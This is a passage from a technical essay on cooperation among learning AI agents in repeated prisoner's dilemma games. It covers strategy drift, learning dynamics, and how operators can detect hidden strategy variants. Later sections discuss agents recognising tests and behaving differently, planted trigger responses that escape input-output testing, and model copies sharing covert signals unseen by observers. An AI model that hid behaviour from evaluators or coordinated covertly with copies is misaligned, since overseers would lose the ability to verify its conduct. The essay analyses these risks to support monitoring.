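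The point where learning stops is also precarious. If q drifts slightly above 5/9, learners gain by cooperating less, either by lowering q or by lowering p. With 1% exploration, the gradient on p is about 65 times as strong as the gradient on q, because partners cooperate much more often than they defect. Learners therefore mostly lower p, which reduces the reward for cooperation, rather than q, which would punish defection. This makes cooperation even less worthwhile for everyone else, and the population can slide into mutual defection.

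### Unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin (October 2026) simulated a population of gradient learners in endless matches. They gave 2,500 agents random starting values of p and q and set the benefit of cooperation at twice its cost. Every response had at least a 0.1% chance of being the opposite of what the agent intended. At each step, all agents calculated how changing p and q would affect their average payoff against the whole population, then updated both values at the same time as everyone else.

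In one simulation, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and the population ended in unconditional defection. In another, each agent had its own fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.39, and the rates averaged 0.2. That population earned nearly the maximum payoff and approached generous tit-for-tat, which in this game forgives about half of all defections.

Both populations first became less cooperative. Against random partners, cooperating more doesn't raise an agent's payoff, so all agents lowered p and q. The fast learners became near-defectors while some slow learners still had a high p. By then hardly anyone cooperated, so p, the response to cooperation, hardly affected payoffs. In a population of pure defectors, the gradient lowers q, the response to defection, 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners therefore lost their high q but kept their high p, which left them close to TFT. Their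 presence meant that cooperating raised payoffs again, and the other agents became cooperative too.

Among defectors, reciprocating cooperation is an unused response, so reward does not maintain it. If agents keep the response anyway, cooperation can return.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates at the point where all agents had stopped forgiving. Agents that had reached this point with unequal rates went on to generous tit-for-tat when all were given the same, sufficiently low rate, while agents that had reached it with equal rates ended up defecting when given unequal ones. The outcome depended largely on the share of agents that still returned cooperation at that point.

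Generous tit-for-tat is not stable in the usual sense, because disturbing a single agent can push the population away from it. In 500 simulations for each type of population, Wolfe and Plotkin moved random fractions of the agents to other strategies. Every agent always returned to fully reciprocating cooperation when the rates were unequal, and none ever did when they were equal. Persistence in this model therefore means that cooperation recovers after disturbances, even though the population doesn't resist all of them.

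A population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added a little random noise to the updates, though an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in defection. In populations of 10 agents, the outcome varied from run to run, while in populations of 1,000 it depended almost entirely on the benefit of cooperation and the spread of learning rates.

AI agents from different developers may well learn at different speeds, while copies of one model that a developer retrains together would learn at the same speed. Real agents would also have to estimate their gradients from a sample of partners, and Wolfe and Plotkin leave open how that would affect the result.

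Their agents learn but never replace each other. If operators also copied whichever agents earned most, defectors could spread in a population that learning alone would have kept cooperative, because generous tit-for-tat has the weakness that Heller identified in belief-free equilibria, where ALLD gains an advantage as soon as a few defectors are present.

### How much of the time Q-learners cooperate

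Q-learning is a widely used method in which an agent keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) → (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)π + δ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, π is the payoff, s′ is the next situation, and α is the learning rate. The last term is the value of the best action in the next situation. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing an action at random.

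Many studies gradually phase out exploration and then check which strategies the agents have settled on. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (July 2026) kept exploration constant, because agents in changing environments need to keep adapting. Their agents never settle permanently, so the study measures how much time they spend in each pair of strategies.

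Meylahn and Schäfer simulated two Q-learners that remembered the previous round and played the prisoner's dilemma for 200 million rounds. They ran the simulation from ten starting points for each of 13,680 combinations of payoffs, continuation probability, learning rate and exploration rate. They explain the results by comparing always defecting (ALLD) with win-stay, lose-shift, the only cooperative equilibrium that remains stable under exploration. An agent leaves an equilibrium when random fluctuations reverse the order of two Q-values, which happens more easily when the values are close.

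The reference game illustrates the idea. Between two ALLD players, cooperating by mistake costs 1. Between two players of win-stay, lose-shift, defecting gains 1 at once but loses 2 in the next round, which has a weight of 0.75, so the net cost is only 0.5. Fluctuations therefore disrupt cooperation more easily than defection. In general, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts that cooperative strategies dominate if

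δ > 2c/[(1 − ε)(b − c − εb)]

where ε is the exploration rate. (This is the form it takes in the donation game.) With b = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 1 without exploration and larger with it, so no continuation probability is high enough. At δ = 0.75 and 10% exploration, the benefit would have to exceed about 4.4 times the cost. TFT, ALLC and ALLD can cooperate much of the time in the reference game when agents copy each other, yet the formula predicts that a pair of Q-learners would mostly defect.

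Meylahn and Schäfer scored the formula's predictions against simulations on a scale where 1 is perfect and always making the same prediction gives at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection took up most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the boundary, the agents often took turns exploiting each other. The formula thus predicts when defection stops dominating, but the agents may not fully cooperate at that point.

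Constant exploration has two opposing effects on cooperation. It makes agents regularly use their response to defection, so that response cannot drift unnoticed for long. But it also interrupts cooperation and makes it less valuable, so the required continuation probability rises with ε. Meylahn and Schäfer also proved that, if the learning rate is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Neither cooperation nor defection is permanent, much as in the evolutionary cycles.

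The study covers only pairs, which can behave differently from populations, as Wolfe and Plotkin found with noisy learners. It also uses exploration rates of at least 10%, because lower rates often took too long to give reliable averages. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that explore in 0.1% of rounds, which would rarely revisit their response to defection.

### The learning rule as a strategy

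An agent's learning rule can be replaced, like any other part of the agent. In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that if evolution produces a stable learning rule, that rule should lead animals to the evolutionarily stable strategy of whatever game they play. Selten and Hammerstein disputed his argument in 1984, in the same commentary in which they criticised the logic of tit-for-tat.

One difficulty with such a claim is that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy to learn. Another is that a partner can exploit the way an agent learns. Suppose that a partner in the reference game practises what game theorists call extortion, defecting first, then cooperating half of the time after the learner cooperates and never after it defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back an average of 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125, so a learner that maximises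 its own payoff learns to always cooperate. It earns 1.125 per round, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always defecting, while its partner earns 3.625.

If learners earn 3 with each other, an extortionist that earns 3.625 against them spreads by copying. Extortionists don't take over completely because they earn only 1 from each other. If the learners adapt immediately, the population settles at five sixths extortionists, and the average payoff falls to 1.44. A rule that always finds the best reply can therefore lose out to a strategy that doesn't learn.

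McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let two learning rules compete. A selfish learner tries a slightly different strategy and keeps it if it raises its own payoff against its current partner. A learner using fairness-mediated team learning mostly looks for changes that raise the partners' total payoff when their payoffs are nearly equal, and mostly for changes that reduce the gap when they are far apart.

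McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs in a nearly endless donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The agents started with random strategies that responded to both players' last moves. When both agents in a pair were selfish, only about 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. When one or both used the alternative rule, most pairs cooperated.

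The alternative rule works even if both agents start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner accepts changes that raise the total, and it begins to cooperate occasionally. Cooperating conditionally can make cooperation profitable for its selfish partner. Two selfish learners never escaped this starting point, because each small step towards cooperation lowered the payoff of the agent that took it.

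To see which rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues entered the average payoffs into the replicator equation. The result depended on how long agents had to learn before selection acted:

| Learning steps before selection | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| fewer than about 20 | selfish learning takes over |
| about 20 to 60 | whichever rule starts out common enough wins |
| more than about 60 | fairness-mediated learning takes over |

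A fair learner gives up some payoff while its partner adapts, and needs time to recover the loss. An operator who judges new agents by their first few interactions would therefore favour selfish learning, even if it leads to worse results later. The numbers are specific to this game and to the size of the changes the learners try.

Both parts of the rule are necessary. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner that only maximises total payoff ends up cooperating unconditionally while a selfish partner defects, and that a learner that aims only for equality often ends up with equal but low payoffs.

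A fair learner's response to unequal payoffs can also be hidden. When agents start with cooperative strategies and earn equal payoffs, a fair learner has no payoff gap to correct. A learner that only maximises the total payoff would then behave identically and earn the same, so it could spread by drift. Selfish learners could exploit it later, just as ALLD exploits ALLC. McAvoy and colleagues did not examine this path, since their agents started each partnership with random strategies and usually had gaps to correct.

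The same argument applies to the ability to learn. Once agents have learned to cooperate, one that stops learning earns as much as one that continues and may cost less to run.

### Learners that anticipate their partners' learning

An ordinary gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learners that also take their partner's next update into account. Such a learner with strategy s₁ tries to increase

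Π₁(s₁, s₂ + η ∂Π₂/∂s₂)

where s₂ is the partner's current strategy, the added term is the partner's expected learning step, and η is the partner's learning rate.

This gives retaliation a value that the ordinary gradient does not include. In a fully cooperative pair, changing q has no effect on current payoffs but affects what the partner will learn. The partner gains by continuing to cooperate while the learner's q is below 5/9, and by defecting once it is above. A learner that looks ahead can keep its q from rising above 5/9, though q may still drift harmlessly between 0 and 5/9.

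The incentive is weaker in a large population. If each partner learns from its average experience with 1,000 agents, one agent's willingness to retaliate hardly affects what that partner learns. An agent that looks ahead must also know how its partner learns. McAvoy and colleagues mention this as a drawback compared with their own rule, which only requires comparing payoffs.

Agents that adapt during a match avoid the first problem, because their behaviour towards a partner depends on what that partner does. Language models can adapt without changing their weights by using the record of the interaction so far (in-context learning). In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied mix of partners. The agents learned to work out what kind of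 partner they faced and adapt to it within the match. This made them open to extortion, and when two such agents tried to influence each other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. The method didn't require built-in assumptions about how partners learn.

The mix of partners probably also affects hidden variants. An agent that meets defectors during training has to use its response to defection, so reward can maintain that response. If a developer later trained the agent only with cooperative copies, the response would go unused again and could drift.

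### Which evolutionary results apply to learners

The invasion threshold is the same for learning agents, because it depends only on what a defector earns from its partners, not on how those partners came to play as they do. The theorem that every equilibrium is open to indirect invasion also still holds, at least for agents that learn within a match and don't randomise. A rule for adjusting one's moves to what has happened so far in the match is itself a strategy for the repeated game, and the theorem covers strategies of any complexity.

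The speed of drift that evolutionary models predict does not apply to learning agents. The speed does not depend on population size when agents are copied, but among learners it depends on how noisy their updates are and how many learners change independently.

The protective effect of mutation carries over to learners that choose among whole strategies and follow the replicator–mutator equation, but not reliably to learners that adjust separate responses. For the latter, exploration can favour either retaliation or forgiveness. Among cooperators, it usually favours forgiveness until defection is already advantageous.

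Some learners do not recover cooperation after it collapses, although evolutionary models predict that it will return. In a finite population of copied agents, chance eventually produces enough TFT players to displace ALLD. A pair of selfish learners that accept only immediate improvements cannot escape defection this way, and neither can a large population whose members all learn at the same rate without noise. Operators of such agents could not count on further training to restore cooperation and might have to reintroduce reciprocating agents.

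## Detecting hidden variants from behaviour

An operator who wants to stop the drift from TFT to ALLC first has to notice it. The operator cannot tell the two strategies apart from the record of past moves as long as everyone cooperates.

### Why a longer record does not help

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to play TFT or ALLC, then watches it cooperate with a cooperative partner for 1,000 rounds. Both strategies produce that record with certainty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1, so the odds remain even, and more rounds of mutual cooperation would not change them.

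The problem also arises with language models. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had six models play 12,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves. They compared each agent's record with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift. If both players cooperated throughout, the record fits every strategy except ALLD. No method can distinguish the other three using such a record, so Han and colleagues list them all. In 28.5% of the records, the agent never defected. Such a record fits ALLC alone only if the partner defected before the last round.

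Estimates for whole populations face the same difficulty. Economists often use strategy frequency estimation, which looks for the mix of strategies that best explains many players' records. If strategy k has share φₖ and players depart from their strategy with probability ε, the likelihood of one player's record is

Σₖ φₖ (1 − ε)^(moves that fit k) × ε^(moves that do not fit k)

When every recorded move is cooperative, the record fits both tit-for-tat (TFT) and unconditional cooperation (ALLC), so the likelihood depends only on their combined share. A mix of 90% TFT and 10% ALLC fits the data as well as a mix of 10% TFT and 90% ALLC.

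*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applied this method to people who played with AI partners. When players could communicate repeatedly rather than only before the game, the estimated share of ALLC, which always cooperates, rose to 40%. The share of grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good, fell by 43 percentage points. The two strategies look the same until a partner defects, so only matches in which someone defected can provide evidence of this shift. The study used a short list of strategies because short histories contain too little data to estimate the shares of many.

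### Waiting for mistakes

Accidental defections provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose 1% of intended cooperative moves fail, and an observer wants to detect a variant of TFT that forgives one defection in ten. Strict TFT never forgives, so one forgiven slip is enough to reveal the variant. The chance that the variant retaliates against n slips in a row is 0.9ⁿ. To catch it with 95% confidence, the observer needs this chance to fall to 5%:

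n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The observer therefore needs 29 informative slips, meaning slips that are followed by another round. In the reference game, an average match has four rounds, three of which are followed by another, so the partner makes 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 informative slips per match on average. Seeing 29 of them takes 29/0.03, or roughly 970 matches.

| Share of defections the variant forgives | Slips needed | Average matches needed to see them |
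| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (ALLC) | 1 | 33 |
| 5/9 | 4 | 130 |
| 10% | 29 | 970 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |

These figures count one response per slip. If the partner plays TFT, the two agents keep retaliating after a slip, which gives the variant more chances to forgive. About 470 matches are then enough to detect the 10% variant.

Mistakes by the watched agent make the task harder. If 1% of retaliations also fail, a strict TFT player will appear to forgive at least one of 29 slips about a quarter of the time. To reduce this error, an observer can wait for 57 slips and identify the agent as the variant only if it forgives at least three. The observer will still detect the variant 95% of the time and misidentify strict TFT only 2% of the time, but will need about 1,900 matches.

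Defectors gain only when the population forgives more than 5/9 of defections on average, so a variant that forgives one in ten is harmless by itself. An operator who needs only that average can pool responses from all agents and, with 100 observed responses, estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

If 100 agents each play one match per generation, they produce about three such responses per generation. Collecting 100 responses takes 33 generations, almost as long as the 35 that a successful ALLC variant takes to drift to the invasion threshold. With 1,000 agents, collecting them takes about three generations, while the drift takes 350. Monitoring is therefore much easier in a large population, provided that someone collects the records in one place.

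### Probing in live play

An agent can also defect once to test how its partner responds, then return to cooperating. In the reference game, the tester earns 4 instead of 3 in the round it defects, a gain of 1. TFT retaliates in the next round, when the tester gets 0 instead of 3. That round has a weight of 0.75, so the loss is 2.25 and the net result is −1.25. ALLC does not retaliate, so the tester keeps the gain of 1.

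If a share x of possible partners plays ALLC and the rest play TFT, the probe pays for itself when

x − 1.25(1 − x) > 0

This requires x to exceed 1.25/2.25 = 5/9, or 0.556, the same share at which ALLD starts to earn more than the residents.

In a donation game, a single defection and permanent defection (ALLD) break even at the same share because each defection has the same expected value, c − δb(1 − x). Defecting always saves c, whatever the partner does in that round, and TFT responds to each defection by withholding b once, in the next round.

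The two thresholds differ if the gain from defecting depends on the partner's move. Axelrod's tournaments used the same payoffs as the reference game, except that T = 5. With those payoffs, a single probe is worthwhile once ALLC exceeds 11%, but permanent defection is worthwhile only above 33%.

In the reference game, an agent that considers only its own payoff has no reason to probe until the population is already vulnerable to defectors. An agent that probes once per match in a TFT population earns less than its neighbours, so selection removes it, although everyone benefits from what it finds out. An operator would have to cover the losses from testing, which are modest. One match in four ends before the partner can respond, so 29 informative probes take about 39 attempts. Against strict TFT, the tester loses about 48 points over these attempts, as much as it earns in four average matches,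 and the partner loses 2.25 points per probe.

A probe reduces the tester's payoff far more when the partner never forgives a defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once. Against such a partner, the tester gains 1 extra point by defecting, then gets at most 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected net loss is at least 5 points at δ = 0.75 and 197 at δ = 0.99.

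Probing is more attractive to an agent that plans to exploit what it finds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a classic strategy called Prober, which cooperates, defects and cooperates again, then decides how to continue based on its partner's response. A predatory version in the reference game would defect in the first round and cooperate in the second. It would then defect for the rest of the match if its partner cooperated in the second round, and keep cooperating otherwise.

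This strategy averages 2.69 per round against TFT and 3.81 against ALLC, so it earns more than the residents once more than 28% of agents play ALLC, which is half the threshold for ALLD. Longer matches raise the threshold for ALLD but lower it for this strategy, which then has more time to use what it has learned. At δ = 0.99, it can enter when only about 2% of agents play ALLC.

Such predators also limit their own spread. TFT earns 2.44 against them and ALLC only 0.56, so they quickly give TFT an advantage over ALLC, leaving fewer agents to exploit. They remove ALLC more effectively than ALLD does, which harms whoever runs the ALLC agents.

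### Testing copies

An operator can copy a software agent and test the copy outside live play, so no partner loses anything and retaliation has no lasting effect. The computing cost can be small. Han and colleagues collected 240,000 decisions for less than $160, including pilot and failed runs.

A tester can learn an agent's strategy by asking about it, without playing a match. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each of the four possible outcomes of the last round to each model and asked for its next move. They asked separately about the opening move and repeated each question 50 times. This method shows a strategy's responses directly, including those that would never arise in ordinary play.

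When Pal and colleagues let the models play each other for at least ten rounds without a known end, every model cooperated in every round, so the models were neutral variants of one another in those matches. Their differences appeared when the researchers described a round of mutual defection. One model always returned to cooperation, another never did, and others did so about half of the time.

Fifty repetitions limit the precision of such a test. If an agent never forgives in 50 independent trials, the tester can rule out a forgiveness rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make the models' answers fairly predictable, so their 50 answers are weaker evidence of how much an agent would vary under ordinary settings.

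A test that describes only one round can also miss responses that depend on earlier rounds. In the one-round test, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When Pal and colleagues described two rounds, it sometimes defected after mutual cooperation because its partner had exploited it in the round before. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of rounds, from five for one round to 21 for two and about 1.4 million for ten.

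It is harder to establish that the copy behaves in the test as the original does in use, because even apparently irrelevant details can affect behaviour. Han and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by the same constant, which changes the units but not the incentives. Across ten such scales, one model's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and every other model's rate varied by at least seven percentage points. At the two smallest scales, all five models in the main analysis cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Testers may therefore get different results depending on whether they write payoffs in dollars or cents.

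An agent's strategy can also depend on its prompt. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to ALLD or something very close to it. A test of the bare model is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with a different prompt will behave, so an operator should test a copy of the complete agent, including its instructions, tools and memory.

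Test results can also become outdated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models against the same scripted opponents, 13 of them in the cooperation games, so that differences in play could not come from the opponents. It found that cooperation varied between model generations as well as between providers. An update may therefore change an off-path response that an operator has already checked.

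Agents might also recognise a test and respond differently. A live partner that defects once could have made a mistake, whereas a prompt that lists every possible outcome looks like an experiment. Using real interaction logs with one move changed would make the test more realistic, but it would not prove that the agent treats the test like live play. Za, Panos and Čuhel also say in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that current behavioural evaluations give limited guidance about risks in deployment.

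### A partner's record with others

An observer can also look at how an agent has treated other partners. If some of those partners defected, the agent's responses to defection are already on record, so nobody has to sacrifice payoff to probe the agent.

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) worked out how much agents must know about a partner's past behaviour to cooperate when they meet a new partner every round. Before each meeting, an agent sees a random sample of its partner's past interactions. Most agents maximise their long-run payoff, but a small share are committed to fixed behaviour, such as defecting at random. Even a very small share of committed agents undermines many of the mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed for sustaining cooperation.

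The results depend on g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l, the gain from defecting against a defector, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. In the reference game, both equal 0.5. They are always equal in a donation game, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does.

| What an agent sees of its partner's past | When cooperation can last | Reference game |
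| --- | --- | --- |
| One action | g < l and g ≤ 1 | borderline |
| Two or more actions | g < l | borderline |
| Whether two or more interactions were free of defection | g < (l + 1)/2 | yes |
| Both players' actions in two or more interactions | g < (l + 1)/2 | yes |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | always | yes |

If g exceeds l, agents gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate. They then have no reason to punish a partner with a bad record, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however many actions they observe. If l exceeds g, observing two actions is enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate with a partner whose sample contains no defections, defect if it contains two or more, and sometimes defect if it contains one. In the reference game g equals l, which Heller and Mohlin treat as a special case.

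In a donation game, the condition in the third and fourth rows requires b to be more than twice c. If b is lower than or equal to that, defecting is so tempting that agents must punish at least half of defections to deter it. Agents that see only whether an interaction went wrong cannot tell the culprit from the victim, so they punish both. Each conflict then leads to at least one more on average, and defection spreads through the population.

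An earlier version, Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2015), applied a test of evolutionary stability to the same question. It found that when agents see both players' actions, cooperation below this limit is stable only for some kinds of mistakes, so more information can make cooperation less secure.

An operator can use these conditions to tell when records can deter defection, but finding ALLC is a different task. The most effective record in the table omits how an agent treated defectors, so that agents can retaliate without harming their reputations. But TFT and ALLC differ only in how they treat defectors. A record of an agent's actions without its partners' moves is also misleading, because an agent that never retaliates has a cleaner record than one that does.

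Two observed interactions are also far too few to identify a variant. If 2% of the population plays ALLD, an agent meets a defector in one match out of 50, and a quarter of those matches end before the agent can respond. In the reference game, an observer would need about 200 of an agent's past matches to have a 95% chance of finding at least one response to ALLD. Logs of both players' moves would provide this record, and a central auditor could hold them without showing them to the agents.

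### Software that recognises strategies

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial records of play for ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift, then trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the record. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were random errors.

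Han and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same researchers, trained a similar network and tested it at higher error rates:

| Errors in the artificial records | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| Mixture of 0% and 5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 81.1% |

The network learned from play against random opponents, which makes the task much easier than it would be in a cooperative population. If the opponent defects half of the time, only one in 512 ten-round records lacks a defection that the agent could respond to, compared with 91% if the opponent cooperates except for 1% slips. Even a perfect classifier can only guess between TFT and ALLC when a record has no such defection, so against the cooperative opponent it would be right about 54% of the time overall.

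Real language models also fit the four strategies poorly. For some models, about two moves in ten departed from even the closest strategy, which corresponds to the hardest test in the table. Han and colleagues found that 95% of the records labelled TFT and 97% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift matched no strategy exactly. They therefore take a label to mean that a model's play resembles a strategy, and don't claim that the model follows it.

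Huynh and colleagues analysed only records for which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. This filter removes records that are ambiguous among the four known strategies, but it does little to exclude a fifth strategy that resembles one of them. They also noted that a short record may fit several strategies, and added rules that assign every label that fits.

Other methods use a language model as the observer. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), an agent reads the history before each round and labels its partner with one strategy from a list. It then simulates several responses to that strategy and plays the most promising one. Its instructions are to give more weight to recent moves if the partner seems to have changed. After a fully cooperative history, however, the agent's choice between TFT and ALLC can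 reflect only its prior expectations.

*Observer, Not Player* (2025) gives a model the similar task of watching rock–paper–scissors and matching each player to a strategy in a catalogue. Strategies are easier to identify in that game because players who vary their moves keep creating new situations, while successful cooperators repeat the same situation indefinitely.

Researchers can distinguish variants that look identical in play by choosing which opponents they face. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), an early study of language models, estimated the models' strategies from games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. Varying that probability showed how the models responded to both rare and frequent defections. An operator could run the same kind of games with copies of deployed agents, and could save work by using a classifier to sort the results.

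### Triggers that no one finds

Random opponents are good at exposing ALLC, which keeps cooperating after any defection by its partner, whereas TFT defects in return. They are much less useful against a variant that changes its behaviour only after one particular sequence of k moves by its partner. A tester who tries the 2ᵏ possible sequences one at a time needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ trials on average and 2ᵏ in the worst case.

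Computer scientists compare such a machine to a combination lock. It needs only about one state per move in the sequence, so a 20-move trigger requires a fairly small automaton. The agent cooperates as usual until the sequence is complete, so its responses don't show the tester whether 19 moves were correct or none. Testing in live play would be even slower, because only one match in 315 in the reference game lasts long enough to complete a 20-move trigger and show the response.

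The tester can do better with a reliable limit on the agent's complexity. If an agent responds only to the last round, the five questions that Pal and colleagues asked cover everything it can do. A deterministic automaton with two states also needs only a few tests. Language-model agents read long histories, and nobody knows a useful limit on how many situations they can tell apart. An operator would therefore have to impose one, for instance by showing the agent only the last few rounds.

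Random testing can still establish that a bad response is rare. If 3,000 random tests reveal nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one such test in 1,000 would trigger it. If triggers arise by accident, the response will then seldom appear in use that resembles the tests. However, a partner who knows the triggering sequence can play it deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a response planted on purpose can also escape every test of inputs and outputs that an observer could feasibly run.

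## Recognising variants through signals, similarity and readable programs

AI agents can get evidence of a partner's strategy before a match begins by exchanging messages, learning how closely the partner resembles them, or reading the program that will choose its moves. They could then respond to that strategy from the first round, provided that agents with other strategies can't fake the evidence.

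### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed how a signal can bring cooperation into a population of defectors. Suppose agents play a single round with the payoffs of the reference game, and all of them defect and earn 1. Cooperation then comes and goes in four steps:

1. A mutant sends a free signal that nobody else uses. It cooperates with partners that send the same signal and defects against everyone else.
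2. Against the residents, the mutant earns 1, the same as they do, so it loses nothing by being rare.
3. When two such mutants meet, each earns 3. If they make up a share h of the population, they average 1 + 2h while the residents still earn 1, so the handshake spreads.
4. An imitator sends the signal but always defects. It earns 4 from each handshaker and leaves the handshaker with 0, so defection takes over again.

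The population ends up as it began, except that everyone now sends the signal, so the signal no longer distinguishes anyone. Robson therefore concluded that a handshake can achieve cooperation only temporarily in the one-shot game.

He was more optimistic about the repeated game, where cooperation seemed to him "ultimately inevitable". Handshakers can then play TFT with each other, so an imitator averages 1.75 per round against them instead of 3 and can't spread. The signal also removes the main obstacle to TFT's spread, which is that TFT does worse than the defectors around it until it makes up one sixth of the population. With fitness equal to exp(payoff), a single handshaker has a 20% chance of taking over a population of 20 defectors, compared with 6.2% for ordinary TFT. With 100 agents, the chances are 10% and 0.5%.

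The handshake makes it easier to leave defection, but the cooperation that inevitably follows is not necessarily permanent. Once everyone sends the signal and cooperates, the handshake does nothing to stop the drift from TFT to ALLC.

### New signals and new imitators

A population whose handshake no longer identifies cooperators can adopt a new one. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. As the mutation rate approached zero, the population cooperated half of the time on average. The abstract of the 2001 journal version gives the weaker result that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

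Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation could last for long periods in simulations with more frequent mutation. It generally did best when mutual cooperation gave a much higher payoff than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator raised that payoff only slightly. In some cases, though, a larger reward for exploitation increased cooperation.

*Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) models a finite population in which signals have no meaning at first and agents evolve responses to them. Cooperative strategies do better in the model when more signals are available.

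Counting strategies suggests one reason. Suppose each strategy sends one of n signals and specifies a move in response to each. There are then n × 2ⁿ strategies, and we assume a mutant is equally likely to have any of them. The table shows the share of mutants that can start a handshake when all residents defect and send the same signal, and the share that can then imitate that handshake and defect.

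| Available signals | Mutants that start a handshake | Mutants that imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 5% |

With more signals, cooperators find a new handshake more easily and defectors take longer to discover it. But the number of signals doesn't account for a second way defectors can exploit handshakers. Handshakers rarely or never meet most of the other signals, so their responses to those signals can drift, and a defector may send one that they happen to cooperate with.

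More signals may not be enough to sustain cooperation when agents meet at random. *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* discusses a simulation with four tags and random encounters, in which agents that cooperated only with their own tag made up 23% of the population and defectors 61%. In an earlier study on a lattice, where agents meet only their neighbours, such cooperators made up about three quarters of the population. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) also found that non-binding messages alone could not sustain cooperation when anonymous agents met at random for a single round.

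### Why residents may miss the signal

A mutant inherits both the signal and the response to it, so two copies recognise each other immediately. Residents have no such response because nobody sent the signal while their strategy was evolving. According to *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), the handshake works if residents either don't see the signal or gain nothing from seeing it. It can fail if residents already use every available signal, or if they respond to an unfamiliar one in a way that makes the mutants earn less than the residents.

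In the simulations of *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, some signals were always rarer than others, and agents lost their adapted responses to the rare ones even though these still occurred. Strategies that cooperated in response to a rare signal could then spread, because doing so seldom lowered their payoff.

Signals can also consist of moves. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* examined strategies trained by simulated evolution to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some learned to recognise copies of themselves by defecting at a particular point and cooperating afterwards. If two agents in the reference game both defect in the second round as a handshake, each loses 2 points in that round, or 0.375 per round on average. This handshake is visible in the record of moves, but a message sent outside the game may not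 be.

*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) studies signals that the intended audience understands and others miss. The paper is about human cooperation, but AI agents also have many channels for such signals, including the wording of a request. Two copies of a model could plausibly share a code of this kind without anyone designing it.

A group label is the simplest signal, and language models seem to give it little weight when favouring their group means giving something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels, let them play a point-sharing game for ten rounds and then tested each one in one-shot decisions. The study covered 18 models and about 4,400 small societies. When agents could keep points for themselves, the effect of the label alone collapsed. They favoured their own group mainly after watching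 its members favour each other, and the stronger models went by an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's. An imitator that copied only the label would therefore gain little from these models, but one that also built up a cooperative record might gain more.

### Similarity scores

An agent may have reason to cooperate even in a single round if it knows that its partner is similar to it. If the two nearly always make the same decision, an agent that cooperates can expect its partner to cooperate too. This reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about its partner's, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice has no effect on what the partner does.

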